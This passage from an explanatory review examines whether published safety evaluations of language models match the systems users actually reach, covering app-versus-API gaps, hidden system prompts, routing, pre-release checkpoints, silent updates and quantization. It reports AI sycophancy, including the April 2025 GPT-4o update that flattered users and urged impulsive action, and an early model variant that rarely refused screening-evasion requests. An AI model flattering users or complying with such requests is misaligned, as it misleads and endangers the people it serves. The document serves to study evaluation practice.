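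Sampling can't easily explain the other striking cases. Grok's website returned a rating of 0 without any reasoning in 13 of 15 runs, and 40 and 42 in the other two, so the average of 5.5 matches none of its answers. Three months earlier, the ratings had been close, at 72 on the website and 75 through the API. Claude Opus 4.1 refused to give a rating in all 15 runs on the web but returned 25 every time through the API. The API runs used a temperature of zero, so they should have produced a refusal if that had been the most likely response there too.

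Lipphardt and colleagues compared how ChatGPT and Gemini handled 100 statements and questions on topics such as religion, politics and hate speech in October 2025. They conclude that the websites consistently moderate their answers more than the APIs, but the evidence for this depends heavily on who does the judging:

| Which answer was more moderated? (out of 100 pairs) | Gemini: web / API | ChatGPT: web / API |
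|---|---|---|
| Two human annotators, working together | 6 / 4 | 3 / 1 |
| GPT-4o | 18 / 9 | 18 / 13 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42 / 6 | 78 / 5 |

In the remaining pairs, the judges rated the two answers as equally moderated or saw no moderation in either. The human annotators saw a difference in only 14 of 200 pairs, and the nine-to-five split among those could easily be chance. The language models agreed with the humans only slightly better than random guessing would. A separate classifier, which rated each answer by itself, marked 86% of ChatGPT's answers as moderated on the web, against 26% through the API. Gemini's rate was lower on the web, at 78% against 89%.

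The two requests also differed slightly, because the instruction to act as an expert went into the system prompt in the API and into the user's message on the web. Neumann, Zafar and colleagues found that models may respond differently to a fact about the user depending on which of these two places it appears in. There was also only one answer per route, so some of the differences may be ordinary variation between runs. The study does show that the web products' answers differ in form from the API's. ChatGPT's answers were about twice as long on the web as in the API, while Gemini's were shorter on the web.

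Personal accounts also make it harder to explain why an app and the API give different results. Fedorinina, Fattakhova and colleagues (2026), in *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?*, gave 11 personality and mental-health questionnaires in Russian to 22 models through APIs. They then had 15 volunteers answer the questionnaires themselves and give them to the chat apps they used regularly, in most cases daily. If an app's scores differ from the API's, the reason may be the provider's instructions or the app's stored memories of that volunteer.

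Each volunteer's scores correlated with their own chatbot's, at between 0.44 and 0.88 over 40 scales. The apps may adapt to their users, but two unrelated profiles would also correlate if most people and most chatbots score low on depression and high on secure attachment. To rule this out, the researchers would have to show that volunteers resemble their own chatbot more than they resemble other volunteers' chatbots.

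### Can API settings reproduce the app?

If researchers could set up the API to behave like the app, they could keep the API's convenience and still learn what the app's users get. Wang and colleagues tried this in two ways.

The researchers first added a system prompt. For five of their seven systems, they found texts online that people believe to be the apps' hidden instructions. With these prompts, agreement between runs through the API fell from 97.2% to 95.4%, which was statistically indistinguishable from the apps' 94.8%.

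The prompts did not close the gap in accuracy. Wang and colleagues report that the average gap, ignoring direction, was 6.5 points without the prompts and 6.4 with them. A simple average of the 45 gaps they list, one for each combination of system and benchmark, is smaller (3.8 points without the prompts and 4.2 with them) but supports the same conclusion.

The average change was near zero, but some individual results changed a lot. On the sycophancy test, the prompt raised GPT-5.4 Thinking's rate of siding with both parties from 15% to 27%, close to the app's 24%. It raised Gemini 3 Flash Fast's rate from 14% to 44%, well past the app's 33%. It lowered Claude Opus 4.6's rate from 21% to 12%, although the app's rate was 32%. In sentence completion, GPT-5.3 Instant scored 88% without the prompt and 91% in the app, but only 63% with the prompt. Adding a circulated prompt to the API may therefore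 move results further from the product's. Circulated prompts may also be incomplete or out of date, so the small average change doesn't show that the real instructions have little effect.

The researchers then varied the API settings for temperature, which tokens the model could choose from, and the amount of reasoning. They tested four models on two benchmarks, BBQ and sentence completion. None of the sampling settings changed accuracy significantly. The amount of reasoning made a difference in one of eight cases, changing GPT-5.4's score by 2.2 points.

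The gaps on those two benchmarks were fairly small to begin with, so the experiment provides little evidence about the large ones. On WinoGrande, GPT-5.4's score dropped 19 points, from 94% for the Thinking version to 75% in the app. The study also found that GPT-5.4 still scored 85% through the API with reasoning switched off completely. If the app had cut its reasoning short, that could explain only about half of the drop.

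### Why outsiders cannot find the cause

A gap between the app and the API could come from different checkpoints, hidden instructions, routing between models, or filters. To separate any two of these, a researcher has to change one while keeping the other fixed. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 10% of requests through the API and 20% in the app, and that only the checkpoint and the instructions could differ:

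| | API's instructions | App's instructions |
|---|---|---|
| **API's checkpoint** | 10% | Unknown |
| **App's checkpoint** | Unknown | 20% |

If the instructions cause the whole gap, the harm rate is 20% for the API's checkpoint with the app's instructions and 10% for the app's checkpoint with the API's instructions. If the checkpoint causes it, these rates are swapped. Both could also be 10%, in which case the extra harm appears only when the app's checkpoint and instructions are combined. Outsiders observe the same two rates in every case, and sending more requests only makes their estimates of those rates more precise. With four layers that can each take the app's form or the API's, there are 2⁴ = 16 combinations, and outsiders can test two. A circulated system prompt lets them approximate a third.

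Nobody can settle the matter from outside, but filters that block answers are a poor explanation for the Stanford results. A blocked answer would have been missing or impossible to score, and 99.9% of the answers received a score. Such a filter also wouldn't turn a right answer to a mathematics problem into a wrong one. Filters could matter more for refusals on sensitive subjects.

Hidden instructions are a plausible cause of the extra sycophancy. Klem and Peters point out that providers want their apps to be warm and supportive, and that other researchers have found more sycophancy in models trained to be warm. The circulated prompts raised sycophancy in both versions of ChatGPT and in Gemini, which fits this explanation. But they had almost no effect on Claude Sonnet and lowered sycophancy in Claude Opus, even though both were more sycophantic in the app. Either the circulated prompts for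 Claude are wrong, or something else makes the Claude app more sycophantic.

Routing may explain part of the Princeton result. Around the time of those tests, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT might pass sensitive conversations from GPT-4o to GPT-5 or to a reasoning model. Kirgis and colleagues found no indication that the API does this. If ChatGPT did so during their tests, some of the replies they recorded as GPT-4o's came from a safer model. Consistent with this, GPT-4o's scores in the app fall between its API scores and GPT-5's. GPT-4o also did better in the app when the user seemed manic than when the user was exploring a conspiracy theory, which would make sense if the router reacted to signs of distress. A system prompt about mental health could have produced the same pattern.

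Wang and colleagues found no sign that providers were sending particular accounts to a different model. BBQ scores did not differ significantly between the three accounts they checked for each provider. But all the accounts for a provider had the same type of subscription, so the check couldn't have detected a difference between free and paying users. It also couldn't have detected a router that chooses a model based on the content of a message, since that router would treat every account alike.

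Different checkpoints are the hardest explanation to rule out, because providers rarely reveal which checkpoint produced an answer in the app. Wang and colleagues call this a central limitation of their study. According to OpenAI's documentation, the GPT-5 endpoint in the Princeton study points to the snapshot currently used in ChatGPT, which makes different weights less likely in that case. But as Kirgis and colleagues note, two services can start from the same model and still differ in later fine-tuning or in how much they compress the weights.

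A provider's staff could run all 16 combinations. Kirgis and colleagues ask companies to at least offer an endpoint that reproduces the chat app as closely as possible, including any router. Outsiders could then test the product's behaviour at scale, although they still couldn't tell which layer caused it.

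## Is the version people use the version that was tested?

Even if an endpoint reproduced the chat app, testing it would cover only the version running that day. Developers test some versions before training ends, and they keep changing the product after release. A safety result can therefore be out of date on launch day, or become so later while the product's name stays the same.

### Why developers test unfinished versions

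Thorough testing can take months. If a developer waited for the final checkpoint, any problem testers found would either delay the release or reach users. Testing checkpoints while training continues leaves time to change the training. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 mentions snapshots from various points in training. Anthropic also gives outside evaluators versions of a model that have had harmlessness training, versions that haven't, or both.

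Early testing changed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra before its release on 17 November 2026. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), the testers got access on 26 October. With the biological classifiers switched off, an early variant rarely refused requests from a benchmark on evading screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request. Variants with the full production safeguards had refused throughout. The early result therefore doesn't describe the released model, or what an ordinary user could have got from the early variant.

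An early result can also support a decision about a later version if it leaves enough room for change. Suppose a developer has decided that a model needs stronger protection if it scores above 50 on a test of dangerous ability. A result from an earlier checkpoint is enough to rule this out if:

score of tested checkpoint + largest plausible change since the test < 50

Suppose checkpoints from three successive months score 22, 26 and 30, and one month of training remains. The final model will probably score in the mid-30s, and the exact figure hardly matters. But if the latest checkpoint scores 47, the developer has to test the final version.

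Changes in refusal rates are harder to predict, because the last stage of training can sharply lower them, as preference training did in the experiment by Lu and colleagues. A developer who tested the model just before that stage would have badly overestimated how often the finished model refuses.

### Tests on earlier checkpoints at OpenAI

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing from months to days. The article, which Goldbach (2025) reproduces in *Need Longer AI Testing Time*, draws on eight people familiar with the company's tests. Some testers had less than a week to test o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI was about to launch, compared with six months for GPT-4.

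The article also reported that OpenAI had run safety tests on earlier checkpoints, then updated them to improve their performance and abilities. Its safety reports referred to "near-final" versions. A former member of the technical staff called it bad practice to release a model that differs from the one evaluated. OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were "basically identical" to what it launched.

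Testers may have to choose between more time and a more final version. One GPT-4 tester said that some dangerous capabilities were found only two months into testing. Two months with a nearly finished version could therefore reveal more than three days with the final one. That holds only if the later changes are small, and OpenAI's reply included no scores that would let readers judge whether they were. The company could have rerun a sample of the tests on the released version and published both sets of results.

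The article also describes a larger substitution. OpenAI had promised to test versions of its models fine-tuned on specialist material such as virology, to see how capable someone could make them, but it had done so only to a limited extent, with an older and less capable model. As The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* points out, the safety report for o3-mini mentions a fine-tuned GPT-4o that could solve one biological task, but gives no such result for newer models. The GPT-4o result is weak evidence of the worst that a more capable model could do. OpenAI answered that there was no agreed way to do this kind of fine-tuning and that its methods were the best it could do.

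In *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, Zvi made a similar complaint about o1, an earlier reasoning model, arguing that the data in its system card did not come from the version OpenAI released. Zvi was unsure whether OpenAI had failed to test the released model in important ways or had only failed to explain what it tested. Readers of a system card often can't tell which of these happened.

### Llama 4 on a public leaderboard

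A developer can also publish a score for one version while releasing another. When Meta launched Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, it cited a score of 1417 from LMArena (also called Chatbot Arena), a public leaderboard where people compare models' answers and choose the better one. In the announcement, which Willison quotes, Meta attributed the score to "an experimental chat version".

That version ranked second, but developers couldn't get it, according to Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* (2025). Meta's website described it as optimised for conversation. LMArena then added the downloadable version, which ranked 32nd according to a social media post quoted in the same article.

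LMArena changed its policies and said that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the entry to appeal to human judges (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that the old rules did not specifically forbid customised entries and that Meta had put "Experimental" in the entry's name. But Meta did not tell readers that the result didn't apply to the model they could download.

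Private testing can inflate a published score even when nobody customises the entry. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) finds that Meta tested 27 anonymous variants on the leaderboard in March 2025, just before the Llama 4 release. If 27 variants are equally good and their scores differ only through independent random errors, the best score will be, on average, about two standard errors above the true value. A developer who publishes only that score overstates the model's quality, and a new test of the same variant will probably give a lower one. The number of variants doesn't show that Meta chose its entry this way.

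The case shows how much two versions with nearly the same name can differ after one has had extra tuning. It isn't evidence that Meta's safety tests covered the wrong version, because LMArena measures which answers people like.

### What system cards from autumn 2026 identify

Anthropic's September 2026 card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 covers two configurations with identical weights. Fable 5.1 is for general use and has extra safeguards in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos 5.1 is for vetted customers. Unless the card says otherwise, its results come from the final snapshots. Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 to find out what the weights can do, and Fable 5.1 to find out what most users will experience. Anthropic says it will note which configuration it used for each result.

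This is more precise than a family name, but it leaves some doubt about Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic describes in one place as having more permissive safeguards and in another as having none. The product also includes more than the final snapshot. The system prompt on claude.ai, for example, contains safety instructions, and Anthropic found that the model dealt better with harmful requests when it had them.

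OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that its figures for earlier models may come from later versions than the ones OpenAI tested at launch. The GPT-5.6 Sol in the Astra card may therefore differ from the one in Sol's own launch card. OpenAI also revises its questions and grading, so a reader who finds two different scores for Sol can't tell how much of the difference comes from the model and how much from the test.

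The card has also changed. On 22 September, OpenAI replaced Astra's results on HealthBench, a health benchmark, because it had misconfigured the original test. The same day, it noted that it had updated some of its alignment evaluations and added Astra's results on the new versions in an appendix. Someone who cites a score from the card without a date may be citing one that OpenAI has withdrawn.

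The scores in OpenAI's launch post come from a range of reasoning settings. According to Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026), OpenAI describes them in a disclaimer as "the maximum at any effort", meaning the best result from any of those settings. It also discloses that the scores come from the best possible conditions and that the models in ChatGPT may differ slightly.

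### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Tests of the exact version that users will get can still miss a problem if they don't measure the behaviour that goes wrong. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this version passed the company's checks.

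OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT since its launch the previous May. Each involved new post-training, so the name "GPT-4o" had already referred to several sets of weights. The April update combined changes meant to make better use of memory, newer data and user feedback. One change rewarded the model for answers that got a thumbs-up from users. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but in its early assessment, OpenAI said that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

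| Check before launch | What it found |
|---|---|
| Automated tests of ability and behaviour | Generally good results |
| Trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the new version |
| Hands-on testing by staff experts | Some thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off |
| Safety tests that could block a launch | Mostly covered harm by malicious users; none tracked sycophancy |

OpenAI launched the update because users in the trial had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision. The trial was poorly suited to detecting flattery because it measured users' approval, through ratings, preferences and patterns of use. The update had trained the model to win approval, and flattering users can improve results on such a measure.

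The launch began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, OpenAI edited the system prompt, which reduced much of the harm without changing the weights. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

Within a week, "GPT-4o in ChatGPT" had therefore referred to the old version, the new version, the new version with a different system prompt, and the old version again. A study of sycophancy that gave only the model's name and the month could have tested any of these. The changes affected many people, since ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

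Afterwards, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process, let concerns about behaviour block a release even when the metrics look good, and announce small updates as well as large ones. It wrote candidly about the decision but gave no sycophancy scores for the two versions. Outsiders can't tell from its account how large the change was or how much the thumbs-up reward contributed.

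### Aliases and silent updates

OpenAI's users at least learned about this update. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) uses the term "silent update" for a change that materially affects what users see but that the provider doesn't disclose and link to a named version and date. The change can be to the weights, system prompt, filters or routing rules.

An alias lets a company replace a model while customers' software keeps requesting the same name. Google says the automatically updated alias of a Gemini model on its cloud service always points to the latest stable version. DeepSeek's release notes list ten releases behind the name "deepseek-chat" over 19 months. If a paper reports a refusal rate for "deepseek-chat" without a date, the result could be from any of the ten.

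A developer who wants the model to stay the same can request a dated snapshot, if the provider offers one. This keeps the weights constant, as long as the provider honours the label, but the filters and servers can still change. In 2025, Anthropic reported three bugs that had affected Claude Sonnet 4 with no change to its API. Routing errors affected up to 16% of requests, and another bug inserted stray characters into answers, according to *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026).

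Safeguards can also change which model answers. In 2026, some requests to Claude Fable 5 triggered a safety flag. In the coding product Claude Code, Opus 4.8 then answered instead, and the switch appeared in a separate log entry rather than in the answer. Through the API, the flag produced a refusal, and the evaluator could retry the request on Opus 4.8 or count it as a failure. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that evaluators split between a "pure" score for Fable 5 and a "practical" score that included refusals and replacements.

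Let f be the share of requests that trigger the flag, a the success rate of Fable 5 on the rest, and b the success rate of Opus 4.8 on the flagged requests. The possible scores are:

pure score = a

practical score with replacement = (1 − f) × a + f × b

practical score with refusals as failures = (1 − f) × a

With invented values of a = 80%, b = 60% and f = 10%, these come to 80%, 78% and 72%. An evaluator who didn't search the logs would have published 78% as Fable 5's score, although another model had handled a tenth of the tasks.

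### Changed behaviour and lost ability

A change in behaviour under the same model name is easy to misread as a decline in ability. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing Over Time?*, which first appeared in 2023, Chen, Zaharia and Zou asked GPT-4 to write programs and checked whether its answers ran directly as code. According to Chishti and colleagues, the share of answers that ran directly fell from 52% in March 2023 to 10% in June.

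Critics replied that changed behaviour is not lost capability. An answer runs directly only if the program is valid and the reply contains nothing else:

share that runs directly = share with valid code × share of those with nothing but code

Suppose 65% of a model's replies contain a valid program in both March and a later month. If 80% of those replies contain only code in March, 52% of all replies run directly. If the model then starts adding explanations or formatting marks, so that only 15% of the valid replies contain only code, the share that runs directly falls to about 10%, even though the model programs as well as before. Testers can distinguish a change in formatting from a loss of programming ability by stripping out the extra text and running what remains.

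Both figures can matter, depending on the claim. If a company's software runs every reply as code, the software fails when the format changes. But the drop to 10% doesn't show whether GPT-4 became less able to write programs, including malicious ones. The same caution applies to a rise in refusals after an update.

Chishti and colleagues also ran a small trial, putting 25 programming prompts to seven Claude models on the web. Sonnet 4 wrote a database function that passed every test one day, but its answer to the same prompt the next day failed a test for safe encoding. They suspect an unannounced change to the infrastructure. But they ran each prompt only three to five times, and some prompts passed in one run and failed in another, so ordinary variation could also explain this failure. Chance is less likely to explain the reversal that the Princeton team found at GPT-5's endpoint, but that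 team couldn't tell what had changed either.

### The same weights at different hosts

When a developer publishes a model's weights, many companies can offer the model under the same name but may run it differently. One common difference is quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits. A model with 120 billion weights takes up about 240 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and about 60 gigabytes at 4 bits, so a host can run the 4-bit version on fewer processors.

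In a simple form of quantization, the host picks a step size and rounds each weight to the nearest whole number of steps:

stored weight = step size × round(original weight / step size)

If weights are rounded to the nearest 0.1, a weight of 0.237 becomes 0.2. Four bits can represent only 16 different values, so many weights that used to differ become equal. The rounding errors are small and partly cancel out, but they slightly change the probability of every token.

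Rounding matters most when two tokens are almost equally likely. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.51 to a token that opens a refusal and 0.49 to one that opens a helpful answer. If rounding shifts these to 0.49 and 0.51, a model that always picks the most likely token (greedy sampling) switches from always refusing to always helping. For a request that the model refuses with probability 0.99, the same shift makes no visible difference. Average scores can therefore stay nearly the same while answers to borderline requests change.

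Abraham and Bucknall examined seven hosts and found that only Together AI disclosed the precision of each model it served. Together AI listed OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b in a 4-bit format, while Groq offered the same weights at an undisclosed precision. A researcher who finds different refusal rates at these two hosts can't tell whether precision caused the difference.

Hosts of closed models also differ in the filters they apply and in when they retire a model. By default, Microsoft's Azure service adds content filters to GPT-5 that OpenAI's own API doesn't have. Anthropic withdrew Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on 20 April 2026, but Amazon's Bedrock service scheduled it to run until 10 September. Customers on another host may therefore still use a model that the developer's current safety documents no longer cover.

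A 2026 forum post illustrates how much results could differ between routes to a model. The test it describes sent the same 100 harmful requests to "gemini-3.1-pro-preview" through Google's own API and through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to various hosts. A panel of 11 language models judged that the system reached through OpenRouter complied with 57% of the requests, and the one reached through Google with 12%.

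These figures shouldn't be used to estimate how much routes usually differ, because they come from one author, one router and 100 prompts. The page also carries a moderation notice citing the forum's rule against text that a language model wrote or edited.

### From a published evaluation to the served system

To apply a published safety result to a product, a customer has to connect the version the developer evaluated to the version the service now runs and the rules and filters around it. Abraham and Bucknall call this connection a chain of custody, the courts' term for the record of who has handled a piece of evidence. They checked whether outsiders can establish it from public documents and ordinary API access.

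The scorecard covers nine companies that offer their own models: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21. Each company could receive up to 37 points for practices such as stable version names, records of changes and reproducible settings. The average was 16.4 points, or 44.4%. OpenAI received the most points (23) and Meta the fewest (8).

The total says little about whether a customer can complete the chain, because a company earns points for many other practices. The individual results are more informative:

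| What the company provides | Companies out of nine |
|---|---|
| Versioned or dated model names in its API | 9 |
| Safety results with numbers | 7 |
| Documentation of names that customers can fix to one snapshot | 5 |
| A central list of which snapshot each alias now means | 2 |
| A safety evaluation that names the exact snapshot tested | 1 |
| A way to confirm that the served system is the one evaluated | 0 |

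Even extensive documentation can leave unclear whether the tested version is the one people use. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 reports results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", but it doesn't state which of them came from "gpt-5-2025-08-07", a snapshot offered in the API. Customers who fix their software to that snapshot can't tell from the card whether OpenAI's safety results apply to it.

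Anthropic was the only company to name the tested snapshot, but Abraham and Bucknall give it just partial credit. Anthropic states in the system card for Claude Opus 4.7 that it ran its evaluations on the final released snapshot. However, some of the scores for dangerous capabilities are the highest from several internal snapshots, including versions without safeguards. Taking the highest score is a sensible way to estimate the worst case, but the result doesn't describe any single version that customers can use.

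A matching model name in an API response doesn't prove that the deployed version is the one that was tested. The provider chooses what name to send, and the name doesn't cover the system prompt or the filters. For chat apps, none of the seven companies with both an API and a chatbot disclosed which dated snapshot the chatbot was using.

Contract terms may restrict outsiders from testing the served system themselves. Six of the nine companies either forbid benchmarking or have broad bans on competing uses that could cover it. Cohere, which had the highest score as a percentage of the points available to it, prohibits benchmarking outright.

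The study measures disclosure, so a low score doesn't mean a company changes its models often or tests them badly. One person scored the companies, and a co-author checked whether the evidence supported each score. Meta's low score is less certain because its API was partly closed to new users during the study. But the central finding doesn't depend on the exact scores, because the researchers searched specifically for any company that let outsiders complete the chain and found none.

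*The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served*, a paper from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, reaches the same conclusion about 13 providers, seven developers and six hosts. None met the full standard in its public documentation. The paper also reports four small probes of deployed systems. In three, behaviour varied: between endpoints for DeepSeek V3, between languages within one deployment, and over 30 days of repeated testing. In the fourth, a system steered users away from a harmful request without refusing it, which a test that counts only refusals could miss. The causes are unknown because nobody outside the providers could link these systems to an evaluated version.

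The model-hosting company Replicate identifies each deployment by a content hash, a short code that is calculated from a file and changes if any part of the file does. An evaluator can record the code and later request the same deployment. Abraham and Bucknall take this as evidence that other companies could do something similar. But a hash of the weights alone wouldn't reveal a new filter or routing rule, and customers of a closed model would still have to trust the company to report the right code.

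They also propose rules for how a provider should respond to a change. A large shift in ability or refusals would require a new evaluation, a smaller measurable drift would require updated documents, and a new system prompt, filter or routing rule would require a public log entry. Deciding how large a shift should trigger each response is the difficult part, and they offer their thresholds only as examples. A company could also keep a model's behaviour stable on the test questions while it changed elsewhere.

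### How a statistical test can check an endpoint

If a model's weights are public, outsiders can check an endpoint without the host's help, for example with a test that Gao, Liang and Guestrin described in 2024. The tester runs the published weights on trusted hardware, sends the same prompts to the endpoint with the same settings, and collects several answers from each. If the endpoint runs the same model in the same way, both sets of answers come from the same probability distribution. The tester therefore checks whether the two sets differ by more than chance would explain.

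The tester first needs a measure of how similar two answers are, such as the share of positions at which their characters match. For each prompt, the difference between the two sets is then:

D = average similarity within the reference set + average similarity within the endpoint's set − 2 × average similarity between the sets

D is close to zero if both sets come from the same distribution, because an answer from the endpoint then resembles the reference answers as much as the reference answers resemble each other. If the endpoint runs something different, the two sets are less similar and D rises.

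To test whether D is too large to be chance, the tester pools the two sets of answers to each prompt, splits them at random into two new sets and recalculates D. Repeating this a thousand times shows how large D tends to be when the split is random. If the original D is larger than 99% of these values, the endpoint probably doesn't match the reference.

Comparing whole answers uses more information than comparing refusal rates. A tester would need about 1,560 answers from each system to detect a fall in refusals from 50% to 45% with 80% reliability at the usual 5% significance level. A change in the model usually also affects wording and length, and D can detect those differences from fewer answers.

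A positive result shows that something differs, but not what differs or whether the difference matters. The cause could be quantization or a different date in the chat template, which Zahran and colleagues found could change answers by itself. A negative result covers only the prompts the tester used. If a host has added a filter for questions about biology, a test that uses only arithmetic problems will miss it.

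Outsiders can't run this test on closed models such as GPT or Claude, because they have no reference weights. They can still save an endpoint's answers and compare them with later ones. Abraham and Bucknall cite Cai and colleagues (2025) and Chauvin and colleagues (2026) on efficient ways to detect unannounced updates from an endpoint's outputs alone. Such monitoring can warn customers that an old safety result may no longer apply, but it can't show whether the endpoint originally matched the version the developer evaluated.

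## Which unit should a study test, and what should it report?

The right unit to test depends on the claim, and a careful test of one unit can be weak evidence for a claim about another. An unannounced update to an endpoint matters to a company whose service runs on it. It hardly matters to a researcher who wants to know whether a stage of training made a model sycophantic, because that researcher can keep comparing two saved checkpoints.

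### Matching the claim to the unit

| Claim | Unit to test | What the test has to include |
|---|---|---|
| A stage of training caused a behaviour | Paired checkpoints from before and after that stage | The same questions, format and sampling rule for both, and ideally several training runs |
| People could do serious harm with released weights | Altered weights, with the refusals trained away | The best available tools, and a comparison with what people can already do |
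| An agent is safe to run | Model, prompt and scaffold together | The tools, permissions and tasks that the agent will have |
| A product gives its users harmful answers | The product, on stated dates | Ordinary accounts, memory and long conversations |
| One set of weights is safer than another | Both sets, in several configurations | The same questions for every combination |

Suppose an audit finds that a chat app flatters its users in 40% of conversations. The audit can't show that preference training caused this, because an instruction to be warm in the app's system prompt could also be the cause. To test the effect of preference training, researchers would run the checkpoints from just before and just after it with the same prompt. If the rate rises from 20% to 35%, preference training added 15 percentage points in that training run, but they would need more runs to make a claim about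 the method. The comparison also doesn't measure how often the app itself flatters users.

When a study tests released weights, the model it compares them with matters as much as the unit it tests. If an altered model answers 60% of the questions about a dangerous procedure, its release may add a lot of risk or almost none, depending on whether an older open model already helps people as much.

An agent's permissions are part of the unit. An assistant that can only read a customer's email needs a different test from one that can also send it, even if the model, prompt and scaffold are identical. An average score is a poor guide to rare but serious actions, such as deleting a database. Singapore AISI therefore advises evaluators to list the failures they won't accept, however rarely they occur, and to fix and retest the system until those failures are resolved. It also recommends checking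 whether an agent did what it claims to have done.

Researchers often test a reasonable unit and then draw conclusions about a much wider one. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) examined 18,574 papers that evaluate language models, many of them in medicine. It estimates that 52.5% of the abstracts draw a conclusion about AI or language models in general instead of the models tested. In its hypothetical example, a study tests GPT-4o mini with no tools or web search and concludes that language models fail at clinical diagnosis. A newspaper then reports that AI fails at diagnosis, and a doctor who reads only the abstract cannot tell how narrow the test was.

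A language model classified the abstracts, and the researchers corrected its errors using 231 papers that people had also coded. The estimate is 50% or 59%, depending on which human coder they treat as right, so "about half" is a fair summary. Some of these general conclusions are justified. A failure shared by ten models from different companies supports a much broader claim than a failure of one small model, and the classification doesn't distinguish between the two.

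### Control or realism

Researchers can fix the input and the snapshot by testing through an API, but they have to test the product to see what its users see. Lo (2026), in *Following the Preference, Missing the Optimum*, used the API to study how well language models recommend apartments in New York. For each of 150 invented renters, Lo assembled 120 real listings. Forty met the renter's limits on rent, bedrooms and commuting time, and the other 80 narrowly failed one limit. Lo then asked three models from OpenAI and Anthropic to pick the best five, in almost 10,000 calls.

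When the models received a plain request, only 1.8% of their recommendations broke one of the renter's limits. But 39% were clearly poor choices, because the same list contained an apartment that was cheaper and closer to work, with at least as many bedrooms.

Lo argues that a product test couldn't have answered this question. A chat app with web search finds its own listings before the model ranks them. If the app leaves out a cheap apartment, testers can't tell whether the model ranked it low or the search never found it. The listings will also have changed by the time anyone repeats the test. Lo says product tests have "high ecological validity and near-zero internal validity", meaning they resemble real use but can't show what caused a result.

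The argument about causes holds up well, because Lo learned things by controlling the list that no product test could have shown. When every apartment on the list was suitable, the cheapest one appeared in 93.7% of answers with ten apartments and 53.5% with eighty. Changing the number of listings and the share of unsuitable ones moved the rate of clearly poor choices from 17.6% to 51.1%, but the extra rent compared with the best listings stayed between $518 and $564 a month. The 39% therefore depends largely on how Lo built the lists, while the extra rent is a more stable finding.

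The argument about repeating a test is weaker, because providers also retire models from their APIs. Ten of the 15 models named in *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) were no longer available when they were queried again on 17 August 2026. One of the ten, Gemma 3 12B, is an open model, so researchers can still download the weights and run them on their own hardware. A study that uses a fixed snapshot of a closed model is repeatable only until the provider withdraws the snapshot.

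Good records help even when nobody can repeat a test. The same study reports an audit of seven of its own claims and assumptions, only one of which remained strongly supported. Existing data were enough to reveal every problem the audit found. If product testers save every prompt and answer, others can check their scoring and calculations years later, although they can't collect new answers from the old product.

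Product auditors object that a controlled experiment is of little use if nobody uses the configuration it tests. Wang and colleagues, who found higher scores through APIs than in chat apps, call this problem a "context-validity gap". Lo's own results on discrimination illustrate it. Lo added a name that sounded Black or white to some requests and mentioned a housing voucher in others. After correcting for the number of comparisons, Lo found no significant difference in the recommendations in 47 of 48. But the models could choose only from a list they were given, whereas earlier studies that let models suggest neighbourhoods freely had found that they steered people by race. As Lo acknowledges, the result can't be extended to open-ended searches, so a housing regulator couldn't use it to clear a product.

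Despite the auditors' objection, the controlled study is useful even to someone who cares only about products. If the weakness with long lists carries over to products, a housing app that passes ten listings to the model should miss the cheapest one much less often than an app that passes eighty. Product testers can check for that difference, and developers may be able to reduce the errors by passing fewer listings.

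Lo's "near-zero" also understates how much control a product test can have. Wang and colleagues controlled the prompts, timing and memory well enough to establish that a gap existed, though not what caused it. The cause may not matter for a claim about how often users get bad answers.

Lo planned a small test of three products with 20 of the scenarios, but didn't run it. A test of that size could reveal a common failure, but if no failure appeared in the 20 scenarios, a true failure rate of up to about 14% would still be compatible with the result at the 95% confidence level. Researchers who want to explain a failure can reasonably start with the API and then look for the failure in the product, but they have to start with the product if they want to make a claim about what users experience.

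### A crossed design

Singapore AISI acknowledges that results from testing complete systems are hard to compare. If a bank's chatbot scores better than a hospital's, the reason could be the weights, the configuration or the questions. A crossed design separates these by testing every set of weights in every configuration with the same questions.

In this invented example, testers put four sets of weights into three configurations and measure the percentage of harmful requests that each system refuses:

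| Harmful requests refused | Single API call | Chat assistant | Agent with tools | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights A | 96% | 90% | 42% | 76% |
| Weights B | 82% | 82% | 52% | 72% |
| Weights C | 76% | 74% | 54% | 68% |
| Weights D | 66% | 66% | 60% | 64% |
| Average | 80% | 78% | 52% | 70% |

The testers can then split each score into parts:

score = mean + weights effect + configuration effect + interaction + error

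The mean is 70. The weights effect is the difference between a row's average and the mean, which is +6 for A. The configuration effect is the same difference for a column, which is −18 for the agent. If these two effects were all that mattered, A would refuse 70 + 6 − 18 = 58% of the requests as an agent. It refuses 42%, so the interaction is −16 (ignoring chance error for the moment):

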